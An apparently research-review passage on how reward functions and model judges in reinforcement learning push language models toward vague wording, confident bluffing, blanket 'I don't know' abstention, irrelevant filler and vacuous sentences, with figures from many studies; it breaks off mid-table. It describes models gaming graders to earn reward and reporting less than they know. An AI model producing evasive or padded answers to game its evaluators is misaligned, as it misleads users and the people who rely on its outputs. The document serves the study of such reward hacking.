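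A model can say little without using phrases like "I'm not sure", and judges treat such answers very differently from ones that contain those phrases. The argument would be much weaker if noncommittal wording meant only those phrases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared specific answers with vague ones on 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. In an example about exercise, the specific answer begins by saying that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", which sounds quite confident and contains no hedge.

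A language model wrote a vague and a specific version of each answer, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models chose the vague version considerably more often than people did, and on average they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three commercial models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may be "less falsifiable, and thus less penalized in training data", but they didn't test that explanation. The vague answers also touch on more topics than the specific ones, so the models may have been rewarding breadth.

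*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted language in journalism, notes that readers tend to fill the gaps in a vague statement with the meaning they prefer, so one message can convince people who disagree with each other. On the minimum wage, for example, "local conditions shape the outcome" can satisfy graders on both sides, while a precise claim will displease those on one side.

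Model judges can also give credit for claims that an answer doesn't make. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that their panel unanimously rejected. In 17.9 per cent, the grader had inferred a required claim that the answer never stated. In another 21.1 per cent, it had checked that the answer was on the right topic instead of looking for the precise claim. A model can therefore earn credit for a claim without the risk of stating it.

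These studies suggest that a reward from current judges would teach a model to avoid "I'm not sure, but employment probably fell a little" and favour "Minimum wages affect employment through several channels, and local conditions determine the outcome". However, the hedging tests all used questions with known answers, and the vagueness test used technical questions. A judge without a correct answer to check against might score a hedge higher, particularly if its instructions ask for balance.

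### Will training find the vague answer?

A model may never learn to give the answer with the highest expected reward, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model already produces occasionally. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a model takes to find such answers. They gave a judge a deliberate weakness, such as a bonus of 0.5 for certain words or for self-praise, and trained a small model against it. In six of eight runs, the model began exploiting the weakness between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it never did.

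The model learned to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting a bonus for particular words at step 116, but took until step 478 to exploit a bonus for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers at first. Wang and colleagues did not plant a bonus for vagueness, but one seems easy to find, since models write sentences like "the effects depend on a range of factors" without special training, and on a disputed question such sentences will often appear in answers that graders like.

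Models learned this kind of wording in two training runs where nobody had deliberately rewarded it. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a video service and is rewarded for matching the videos that people clicked. In a pilot, the model learned to append clauses mentioning several things the user might have meant. The relevance grader gave slightly higher scores to queries with more keywords, so covering several meanings earned more reward than choosing one.

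*ClaimDiff-RL* reports the other case, a baseline image-captioning model trained with a judge that gave each caption a single mark out of ten. The marks rose quickly, and the captions got much shorter. They contained fewer false details but left out more of the picture. On a separate test, the model's score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge had no reference caption, and to 37.0 when it had one.

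The researchers' own method judges individual claims, which let them vary how heavily the reward punished serious errors. Moving from equal weights to the strongest setting reduced false details from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption and raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92. Both changes are in the direction the threshold implies for a larger penalty. The researchers also treat hedging as a known way of gaming the reward, and deduct marks when a caption uses phrases like "possibly" or "A or B" too often.

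Even though the judge could see the picture, it found fewer omissions without a human reference caption to compare against. It found 0.44 missing facts per caption without the reference and 0.80 with it, on the same set of captions. A grader facing a disputed question has neither a picture nor a reference.

The division in GRPO's formula works against complete vagueness because it can cancel the size of the penalty. If the seven vague answers in the earlier example earned 0 instead of 1, the committed answer would get an advantage of +2.6 when the grader accepts it and −2.6 when the grader rejects it, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. At an acceptance rate of 0.55, its average advantage would be slightly positive, although its expected reward at a penalty of 3 is −0.80. With seven committed answers and one vague one, the vague answer would have an average advantage of about 0.35 if the grader's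 decisions are independent. Training might therefore settle on a mixture of vague and committed answers. Variants of GRPO that leave out the division should follow the threshold more closely.

### When the same reward favours bluffing

The formula can also reward a confident bluff, so it does not always favour vagueness. If graders accept an uncheckable claim 80 per cent of the time and the penalty is 3, stating the claim earns 0.2 on average, even when the model gives it only a 30 per cent chance of being true. With a grader who knew the answer, the same claim would earn −1.8 on average. The bluff is rewarded in the first case, as a vague answer is when graders are divided, because the reward depends on whether graders accept the answer.

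Judges that penalise hedging further encourage models to make a claim, because a noncommittal answer then earns less. If a rejected claim is penalised by 1, lowering the reward for a noncommittal answer from 0 to −0.5 halves the acceptance rate that a claim needs, from 50 to 25 per cent. A bonus for sounding sure has a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that when two copies of a response differed only in their confidence score, reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, even for responses that people had rejected.

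The usual reward for mathematics and coding is an extreme case because it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Both $L$ and $v$ are therefore zero, which makes the threshold zero, so any guess with some chance of being correct is worth making. Mohamadi and colleagues think this explains their results from testing 11 frontier models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that "I don't know" would lose none. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and still got more than 10 per cent of the answers wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that answers everything and gets 10 per cent wrong loses 9.1 points per question on average. However, the penalty was only stated in the prompt, so the results show how strongly the models tended to answer despite it, not how training with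 a real penalty would have changed them.

Rewards for content can also produce bluffing in longer answers. Many of the checklists Mahmoud and colleagues used give credit for mentioning something but have no item for errors. Even with a strong grader, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct than the original's. The link with the checklist is a correlation, but it is consistent with a reward where adding a claim can earn points and rarely loses any.

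Before training begins, a developer can estimate which kind of answer a particular grader will reward most. The developer can write committed, hedged and vague answers to the same disputed questions, including committed answers on opposite sides, and compare their average scores.

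## Short answers: when training collapses into the unchecked option

Several teams have trained small models with rewards that give credit for one answer without checking it. In most of these experiments the unchecked answer is "I don't know", which gets the same reward whether or not the model knew. The questions have reference answers, so the researchers could see what a model gave up by choosing the guaranteed reward. Some models learned to decline mainly the questions they would have got wrong, and others stopped answering altogether.

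### Where paying for abstention helps

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained it with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and supplied documents from a search with each question. For comparison, they trained another copy with a two-way reward that gave "I don't know" the same −1 as a wrong answer. The percentages below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

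| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |

The three-way reward halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four points compared with the two-way reward. The model trained with it had evidently learned something about which questions it could answer. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time and was wrong the rest, while the copy trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time. On grade-school maths problems, most of which it could solve, it abstained only 2.7 per cent of the time.

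Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for "I don't know" set the break-even confidence at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The model abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 per cent of questions respectively. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct answers by about 1 point. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by about 6.

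They conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but their headline score is correct answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would come out ahead, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much an honest "I don't know" is worth to the user.

### How abstention collapses

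Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with the same reward of 1, 0 and −1 in *KARL*. They trained a model on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, without giving it documents to read. Abstention rose steeply early in training while accuracy fell. In a run with batches of 64 questions, the model soon answered "I don't know" to everything. All the answers in each group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

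Gao and colleagues trace this abstention collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving six wrong answers, which score −1 each, and two "I don't know"s, which score 0. The mean reward is −6/8, or −0.75, so each abstention scores 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer scores 0.25 below it. Training then makes abstaining more likely, even though the model learns nothing about the question from a group with no correct answer.

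Lowering the reward for abstaining would not help much here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This turns the 0.75 advantage into about 1.7, and the result would be the same if "I don't know" earned −0.9 instead of 0. Training also still favors abstaining when one answer in the group is correct. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean is −0.5, so abstaining scores 0.5 above it.

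Gao and colleagues sampled groups of responses from two models before training. Among the groups that could affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. This may be why the reward did better on CRAG with documents, where the model answered more questions correctly at the start. Wei and colleagues' results without documents fit this explanation. Qwen2.5 7B answered only 30.6 per cent of CRAG questions correctly before training, and afterwards it abstained on about two-thirds of them. But the two teams also used different training questions, and neither isolated the cause.

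KARL addresses this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the group. If any of the eight answers is correct, the question counts as solvable, and "I don't know" earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, "I don't know" earns 1. This would still push the model hard towards abstention early on, when many groups contain no correct answer, so the training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of wrong answers and abstentions doesn't push the model towards either. In the second, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

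| Result on NaturalQuestions (correct / abstained / wrong, %) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

Both stages matter. With only the group-dependent reward, Llama answered 36.0 per cent of questions correctly and abstained on half. When the whole first stage used the simple reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and didn't resume in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reinforce.

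Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention, and KARL leads on it for both models. On correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what the reward of 1, 0 and −1 adds up to, KARL leads with Llama, by 26.0 to 23.4, but trails with Qwen, by 2.1 to 6.8. The Qwen model that declined 83 per cent of questions gave half as many correct answers as before training, but scored much higher on its own reward.

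The paper's closest example of vague wording is in its appendix. When a language model judged every answer as correct, wrong or abstaining, the model in training learned to write ambiguous answers. The judge could count such an answer as correct if it contained the right answer and as abstaining if it didn't, so the model in training avoided the penalty either way. Gao and colleagues give no figures for this. Their fix is a program that searches for phrases such as "I don't know" and records any answer containing one as an abstention. Only the remaining answers go to the judge.

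That fix stops the model from earning a point for an ambiguous answer, but the model can still avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by adding that it doesn't know. In one example, the question is what will happen after farmers drive away the hawks that eat their chickens. The reference answer is that mice and rats will multiply. A model trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 replied that the chicken population would probably grow, "but I don't know the exact outcome", and the evaluation counted this as an abstention. If training used the same rule, that last clause would have raised the reward from −1 to 0.

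### Predicting which answer wins

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tries to predict such collapses before training starts. In one of its tasks, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), which a program then tests. If it answers "correct", there is nothing to test, because passing tests doesn't prove that a function has no bugs.

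The model earns $b$ for answering "correct", which is not checked, $r$ for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that works, and nothing if the counterexample fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the share of the model's counterexamples that work. The simple prediction is that honest answers survive training when $pr/b > 1$. This is the break-even rule for committed claims, with the bluff in place of the noncommittal answer.

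The simple rule leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and training reinforces it, which also makes the model more inclined to say "correct" about buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes honest answers on buggy functions more likely exactly when

$$\tilde{p}\,r/b > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ (kappa) is the pull from the correct functions, relative to the strength of the push on the buggy ones:

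$$\kappa = \frac{s\,c}{b} \cdot \frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

Besides $b$, this formula contains:

- $W_t$ and $W_o$, which measure how undecided the model still is about the buggy functions and the correct functions respectively. A function on which the model's verdict is a coin toss adds 1/4, and one that always gets the same verdict adds 0.
- $c$, the average amount by which the right verdict outearns the wrong one on correct functions. In the Python task this equals $b$.
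- $s$, which measures how far training on a correct function shifts the verdict on buggy ones, compared with training on another buggy function. It is 0 if the model learns the two verdicts independently and 1 if training shifts them equally.

The tilde on $p$ means that the success rate gives most weight to functions on which the model is undecided. For one of the Python models, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 and $s$ was 0.89 before training, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. If $p$ is the ordinary success rate, $pr/b$ had to reach about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. As the model settles on the correct functions, $W_o$ and $\kappa$ fall, and the threshold moves back towards 1.

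They tested the rule on two Python models, on grade-school maths, and on logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. In each puzzle, the model is given facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. It can support "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a full list of what does follow. They deliberately set the reward for "derivable" without a valid proof to $b$, so that this answer resembles "correct" in the Python task. Honesty is the share of underivable puzzles that the model calls underivable.

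Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honesty of 20 per cent or less. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 collapsed. When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time.

### The race

To isolate the effect of improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery pays for an honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the model's success rate before training. Both rewards therefore have the same expected value at the start, but under the lottery a better proof earns no more than a worse one. These are the results for the easier Datalog puzzles, where $p$ was 0.77:

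| $pr/b$ | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| 1.07 | 94–96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.95, bluffing gets slightly more reward than trying, so attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only valid attempts, so the remaining ones improve. Trying gets more reward than bluffing once its success rate passes 0.81, and the rate rose to about 0.87. All four models trained with the checker recovered, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed. At 0.80, attempts disappeared before they had improved enough. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker avoided collapse, and none with the lottery did.

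Training changed what the collapsed models reported much more than their ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Before the reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. After a collapse on the easier puzzles, the models called nearly every puzzle derivable, but the probe still ranked a derivable puzzle above an underivable one 92 to 99 per cent of the time.

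### The dip, the ceiling and a schedule

Because $\kappa$ starts high, runs just above the threshold get worse before they get better. On the easier Datalog puzzles, honesty fell from 99 per cent to between 84 and 94 per cent, then mostly recovered. The dip was much deeper in the Python task. At a ratio of 1.25, one model initially called 66 per cent of buggy functions buggy, but this fell to zero by step 30 and had recovered to only 39 per cent at step 100. A developer who stopped the run at step 30 would have mistaken the dip for a permanent collapse.

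$\kappa$ becomes zero when the correct functions are removed from training. In the one run without them, the dip disappeared. After ten steps, the model called 92 per cent of buggy functions buggy, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct function buggy.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a similar effect. The formula predicts that, for both Python models, once the ratio exceeds about 2.15 to 2.2, the push from the buggy functions also changes the verdict on correct ones. At a ratio of 2, the models recognised 79 and 78 per cent of correct functions, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45 and 52 per cent. Their scores on buggy functions still looked excellent, so measuring honesty on those functions alone would have missed the damage.

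The race suggests starting with a generous reward, so that attempts improve and the other verdict settles, and reducing it afterwards. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on harder Datalog puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, calculated from the original model's success rate. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent honest and ended between 20 and 47 per cent. They also tried first rewarding only verdicts with valid proofs or lists, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. When training continued with the same reward as before, the improved model stayed at least 67 per cent honest in three runs. All three runs started from the same improved model, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

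### The price of "I don't know"

In the maths experiment, the unchecked option is to abstain by saying "I don't know". The model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was right on 70.1 per cent of the questions it answered. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward and dividing by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change how the options compare, and the rewards become 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for an abstention.

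On this scale, answering earns $0.701 \times 1 + 0.299 \times 0 = 0.701$ on average. The simple rule therefore predicts that answering will collapse if "I don't know" pays more than 0.701, which corresponds to a penalty of about 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model at four penalties around that value:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent pay for "I don't know" | Problems the model declined |
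|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1–3% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 99% or more |

The run at 0.75 did not collapse as expected, because the model's accuracy when it answered passed 75 per cent within 40 steps, after which answering again brought a higher reward than declining. At 0.90 the model would have needed to be right 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy reached only 77 to 80 per cent before it stopped answering. It then declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Those problems were worth answering at any of these penalties, so the model had learned to decline in general instead of judging each problem separately.

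Mohamadi and colleagues had seen both patterns on logic puzzles with Reinforced Hesitation, their method of penalising wrong answers. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the model as abstaining too much for a while under one penalty, then recovering, but ending up declining every puzzle under a harsher one. Mohamadi and colleagues interpreted the temporary excess as the model learning where to abstain. The race is another possible explanation, and repeating the runs with a lottery could test it.

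The threshold also depends on the algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that with the division, honest answers on the easier Datalog puzzles would survive at a ratio as low as about 0.77, but they didn't train a model to check.

### From checkable tasks to disputed questions

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Those in *Honesty Is a Race* had fewer than 4 billion and trained for no more than 200 steps, often with a single run per setting. All the tasks had answers that could be checked with a program or a reference. The unchecked option was a fixed verdict or an explicit "I don't know", so apart from the ambiguous answers in the KARL appendix, these experiments don't show a model learning to write vague prose. Gao and colleagues say that a reward with only three outcomes is poorly suited to long answers.

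The result carries over to a disputed question only if judges reliably reward vague answers, whatever the truth is. Current judges seem to do this more for smooth generalities than for open hedges. The model also has to produce both vague and committed answers to the same question, so that training can compare them.

The acceptance rate then takes the place of $p$. In the minimum wage example, 55 per cent of graders accept the claim that the rise led to job losses. With a penalty of 3 and a reward of 0 for a vague answer, adding 3 to every reward gives $b = 3$ and $r = 4$, so $pr/b$ is about 0.73. This is below 0.80, the ratio at which every Datalog run collapsed. With a penalty of 1, the ratio is 1.10, and the model should keep giving committed answers.

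A model that starts below the threshold can recover only if it learns to raise the acceptance rate of its committed answers before it stops giving them. With a checker, it can do this by writing better proofs. If graders accept 55 per cent of claims about the minimum wage however good the evidence is, they act like the lottery, and the model cannot recover. If their opinions are predictable, it can recover by stating the popular answer. It can recover honestly only if graders accept well-supported claims more often than poorly supported ones.

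There may also be a counterpart to $\kappa$. On some questions a noncommittal answer is correct, such as when nobody has collected the relevant data, and a good grader will reward it. If the model learns a general style from those questions, it will also become more evasive about the minimum wage. Rewarding committed answers heavily could instead teach it to make definite claims where no one has any evidence. How strongly either habit spreads in ordinary prose is unknown, but a developer could test for it by including both kinds of question in training and scoring them separately.

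## Long answers: what models drop, add or blur

A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others, so graders usually have a language model split it into short claims that each state one fact. The same model or another then compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia or a web search and marks it supported or unsupported. If $F$ of the $T$ claims are supported, factual precision is $F/T$.

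The easiest way to raise this score is to claim less. A new claim raises the expected precision only if its acceptance rate is higher than the answer's current precision. Suppose an answer to the minimum wage question makes ten claims about details such as the date of the rise and the hourly rates, and the grader accepts nine. Adding "the rise reduced employment", which 55 per cent of graders accept, lowers the expected precision from 90 to about 87 per cent. Adding "many young people work in hospitality", which nearly every grader accepts, raises it to about 91 per cent. A model maximizing precision should therefore cut the disputed conclusion first, even though the reader asked for it.

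### Dropping claims

Some stricter schemes reward an answer only if every sentence in it is supported. If each sentence independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a five-sentence answer earns the reward 77 per cent of the time and a twenty-sentence answer 36 per cent. Adding one sentence with a 55 per cent chance of passing would cut either figure by almost half.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with this all-or-nothing reward. Claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.4 to 8.6 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21 to 41 per cent for Qwen and from 21 to 51 per cent for DeepSeek. But scores on checklists of the points a good answer should include fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for Qwen and from 0.36 to 0.16 for DeepSeek. These drops occurred even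 though the reward included a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers had shrunk sharply within a few training steps.

A reward for checklist coverage alone had the opposite effect. Trained on it, Qwen3-4B made 36.0 claims per answer, and only 10 per cent of its answers had no unsupported sentences. In a weighted sum of support, coverage and relevance, one unsupported sentence no longer cancels the credit for everything else. With that reward, the model made 24.9 claims per answer and 27 per cent of its answers had no unsupported sentences, both higher than before training.

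Scores can also depend on how the grader scores an answer that contains no claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models using five published methods for making them more factual. After training with one of these methods, FAITH, the model wrote biographies about 3 words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model. This is probably because FAITH first trains the model on short reference answers, not because of its reward. The biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, down from 12.0, but their precision was 0.37, slightly above the untrained model's 0.35.

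On a set of more general requests, most of FAITH's answers contained nothing to check. Its precision was 0.10 when those answers counted as zero and 0.78 when the researchers left them out. The untrained model scored 0.62 when such answers counted as zero. In a training reward, this scoring choice would determine the reward for a noncommittal answer.

Leaving out refusals can make a model look better in the same way. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model of another method, KnowRL, on 500 short factual questions. It correctly answered 5.7 per cent of the questions it attempted, compared with 2.0 per cent for the model it was trained from. But it declined 93 per cent of the questions, up from 10 per cent, and gave two correct answers instead of nine.

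### Adding claims that cannot fail

*Core* (2024), a paper on factuality scores (not the video-search study *CoRe*), points out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score as a biography of Joe Biden. The researchers tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies full of vague and obvious facts. These scored 83.0 per cent for precision, while the model's normal biographies scored 54.0. Even GPT-2, a much weaker 2019 model, scored 82.2 per cent after the same tuning. The researchers designed the training examples to exploit the score, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn the same trick from reward training.

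The proposed remedy is to filter the claims before checking them. The filter starts from a list of background statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists", and discards claims that those statements already imply. Where one claim implies another, it keeps only one, usually the one that is more surprising given the background. Surprise is measured as $-\log P(c \mid H)$, where $c$ is the claim and $H$ is the background statements. This measure is close to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf. With the filter, the tuned Mistral's score fell to 36.2 per cent and GPT-2's to 0.7, while normal biographies still scored 49.6. A developer could add "the effects of minimum wages depend on local conditions" to the background list, so that answers would get no credit for saying it.

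*Learning to Reason for Factuality* shows what happens when a model trains on such scores. Its reward has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second pays for detail, measured by the number of supported claims, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. In the third, $W$ is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

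| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail (0.01), relevance (0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
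| Precision, detail (0.1), relevance (0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone raised it by 24.7 points but led to the low win rate mentioned earlier, with GPT-4o as the judge. Adding a small reward for detail improved both precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9 per cent. The researchers found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent and lowered precision by less than two points. Giving detail a larger weight brought the problem back.

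In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and offered to say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, which earned high marks for both precision and detail.

The paper's introduction warns that a reward for factuality alone teaches models to write much shorter answers, but that didn't happen in these runs. Supported claims rose in every run, so the model was gaming the reward through irrelevance and generality rather than brevity. The 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent shorter answers. An answer with a single claim that the grader judges supported earns only 0.5 from the first term, while one with ten supported claims out of ten earns 0.91. As Amatya and colleagues note, the term favours answers with more claims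 when precision is the same.

Answers did get shorter at an earlier stage of the same project. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. This raised precision to 55.9 per cent but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. The imitation stage also taught the model a new reasoning format, which may explain part of the drop.

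None of the three reward terms gives the model much incentive to answer a disputed question. In the example of nine supported claims out of ten, adding a claim raises the first term on average only if the claim's acceptance rate is above 82 per cent. Including the detail term with a weight of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 73 per cent. The claim that the rise reduced employment has an acceptance rate of 55 per cent, so adding it would still lower the expected reward, while a remark about hospitality workers would add more to the reward than before. Only the relevance term could reward answering the question, and its weight is small.

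### How much filler training adds

Amatya and colleagues call a claim filler if it is supported but irrelevant to the question, and they found that the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer. In one example, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. Its answer began and ended by saying that it had no information about him, and the rest described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, which has a maximum just under 1.

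The model openly says that it doesn't know, so that answer isn't evasive. But "I have no information about him" on its own contains no supported claims and would have received no reward from the first term, which encourages the model to pad an honest abstention.

It is less clear whether training makes filler more common. Filler appeared in 36 per cent of the biographies written by the model trained with this reward, the low end of the 36 to 46 per cent range for methods that wrote full-length answers. The reproduction ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and its first version, which produced the Suarez answer, left out the relevance term. Including that term made no measurable difference, perhaps because the run was short. The original experiments remain the better evidence that training on precision makes answers less relevant, although that conclusion is inferred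 mostly from a model judge's preferences.

A substantial part of what these graders reward is filler. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a model had labelled irrelevant, the precision of methods that gave long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. They treat these drops as upper bounds because their human annotators confirmed only 55 per cent of the "irrelevant" labels in a sample.

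Rewards for completeness produce another kind of padding. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that give credit for each checklist item an answer covers. Models trained this way wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or incorrect content, and on one medical test they won 10.6 per cent of comparisons with the original model. When the researchers added a term to the reward requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 68.0 per cent.

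### Sentences that need no evidence

A sentence can be on topic and still contain no new information. To test for this, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, reuse the program that checks whether retrieved passages support a sentence, replacing the passages with the question. They call a sentence vacuous if the question alone supports it. Their example is "The song was released" as an answer to a question about a song.

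The researchers trained models to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded them by the share of sentences in each answer that the passages supported. A sentence copied from the passages is almost guaranteed to count as supported, and Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy. The researchers then tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

| Training | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
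|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Share of supported sentences | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With drift penalty | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The plain reward made answers much shorter but did not make vacuous sentences more common. They became more common only when a penalty made copying less attractive, which suggests that a model uses empty wording once copying is no longer the easier way to be safe. Many of the vacuous sentences in the last row may be refusals, because the two percentages are so close.

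The researchers also found that GRPO, which scores answers as a whole, hardly distinguishes useful sentences from vacuous ones. Among the sentences whose probability it would change, it would raise the probability of 75.5 per cent of the useful ones and 58.8 per cent of the vacuous ones. Their alternative compares sentences with one another and rewards only those that the model wrote itself, that the passages support and that say more than the question. Averaged over five sets of questions, this reduced Qwen3.5-9B's vacuous share from 27.9 to 13.3 per cent. Without the vacuity test, the share was 19.1 per cent. But the new reward also made the model refuse less often when the passages did not contain the answer, and a judge preferred the original model's refusals on those questions.

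The vacuity test detects answers that restate the question, which is only a small part of evasion. On the minimum wage question, it would catch "the region raised its minimum wage three years ago". It would probably miss "some studies point to job losses while others do not", because the question does not imply that claim and any good collection of passages would support it.

### Blurring under a reward for approval

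Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured vague wording directly before and after training. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true, and they look for four kinds:

- Weasel words are qualifiers and attributions that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say".
- Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance.
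- Paltering means using true statements to mislead, for instance by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident statements made without evidence.

The main test is a simulated shop where an assistant helps a customer choose between products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant has some or all of the product details. The trained models, versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, came from the earlier study that created these scenarios. Their reward was the customer's immediate satisfaction, so this was training for approval, not honesty. Liang and colleagues also used a collection of advice scenarios and a political neutrality test, which includes prompts about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. A language model labelled the answers. All four kinds became more common on every test:

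| Reported increase after training (%) | Shop | Advice | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
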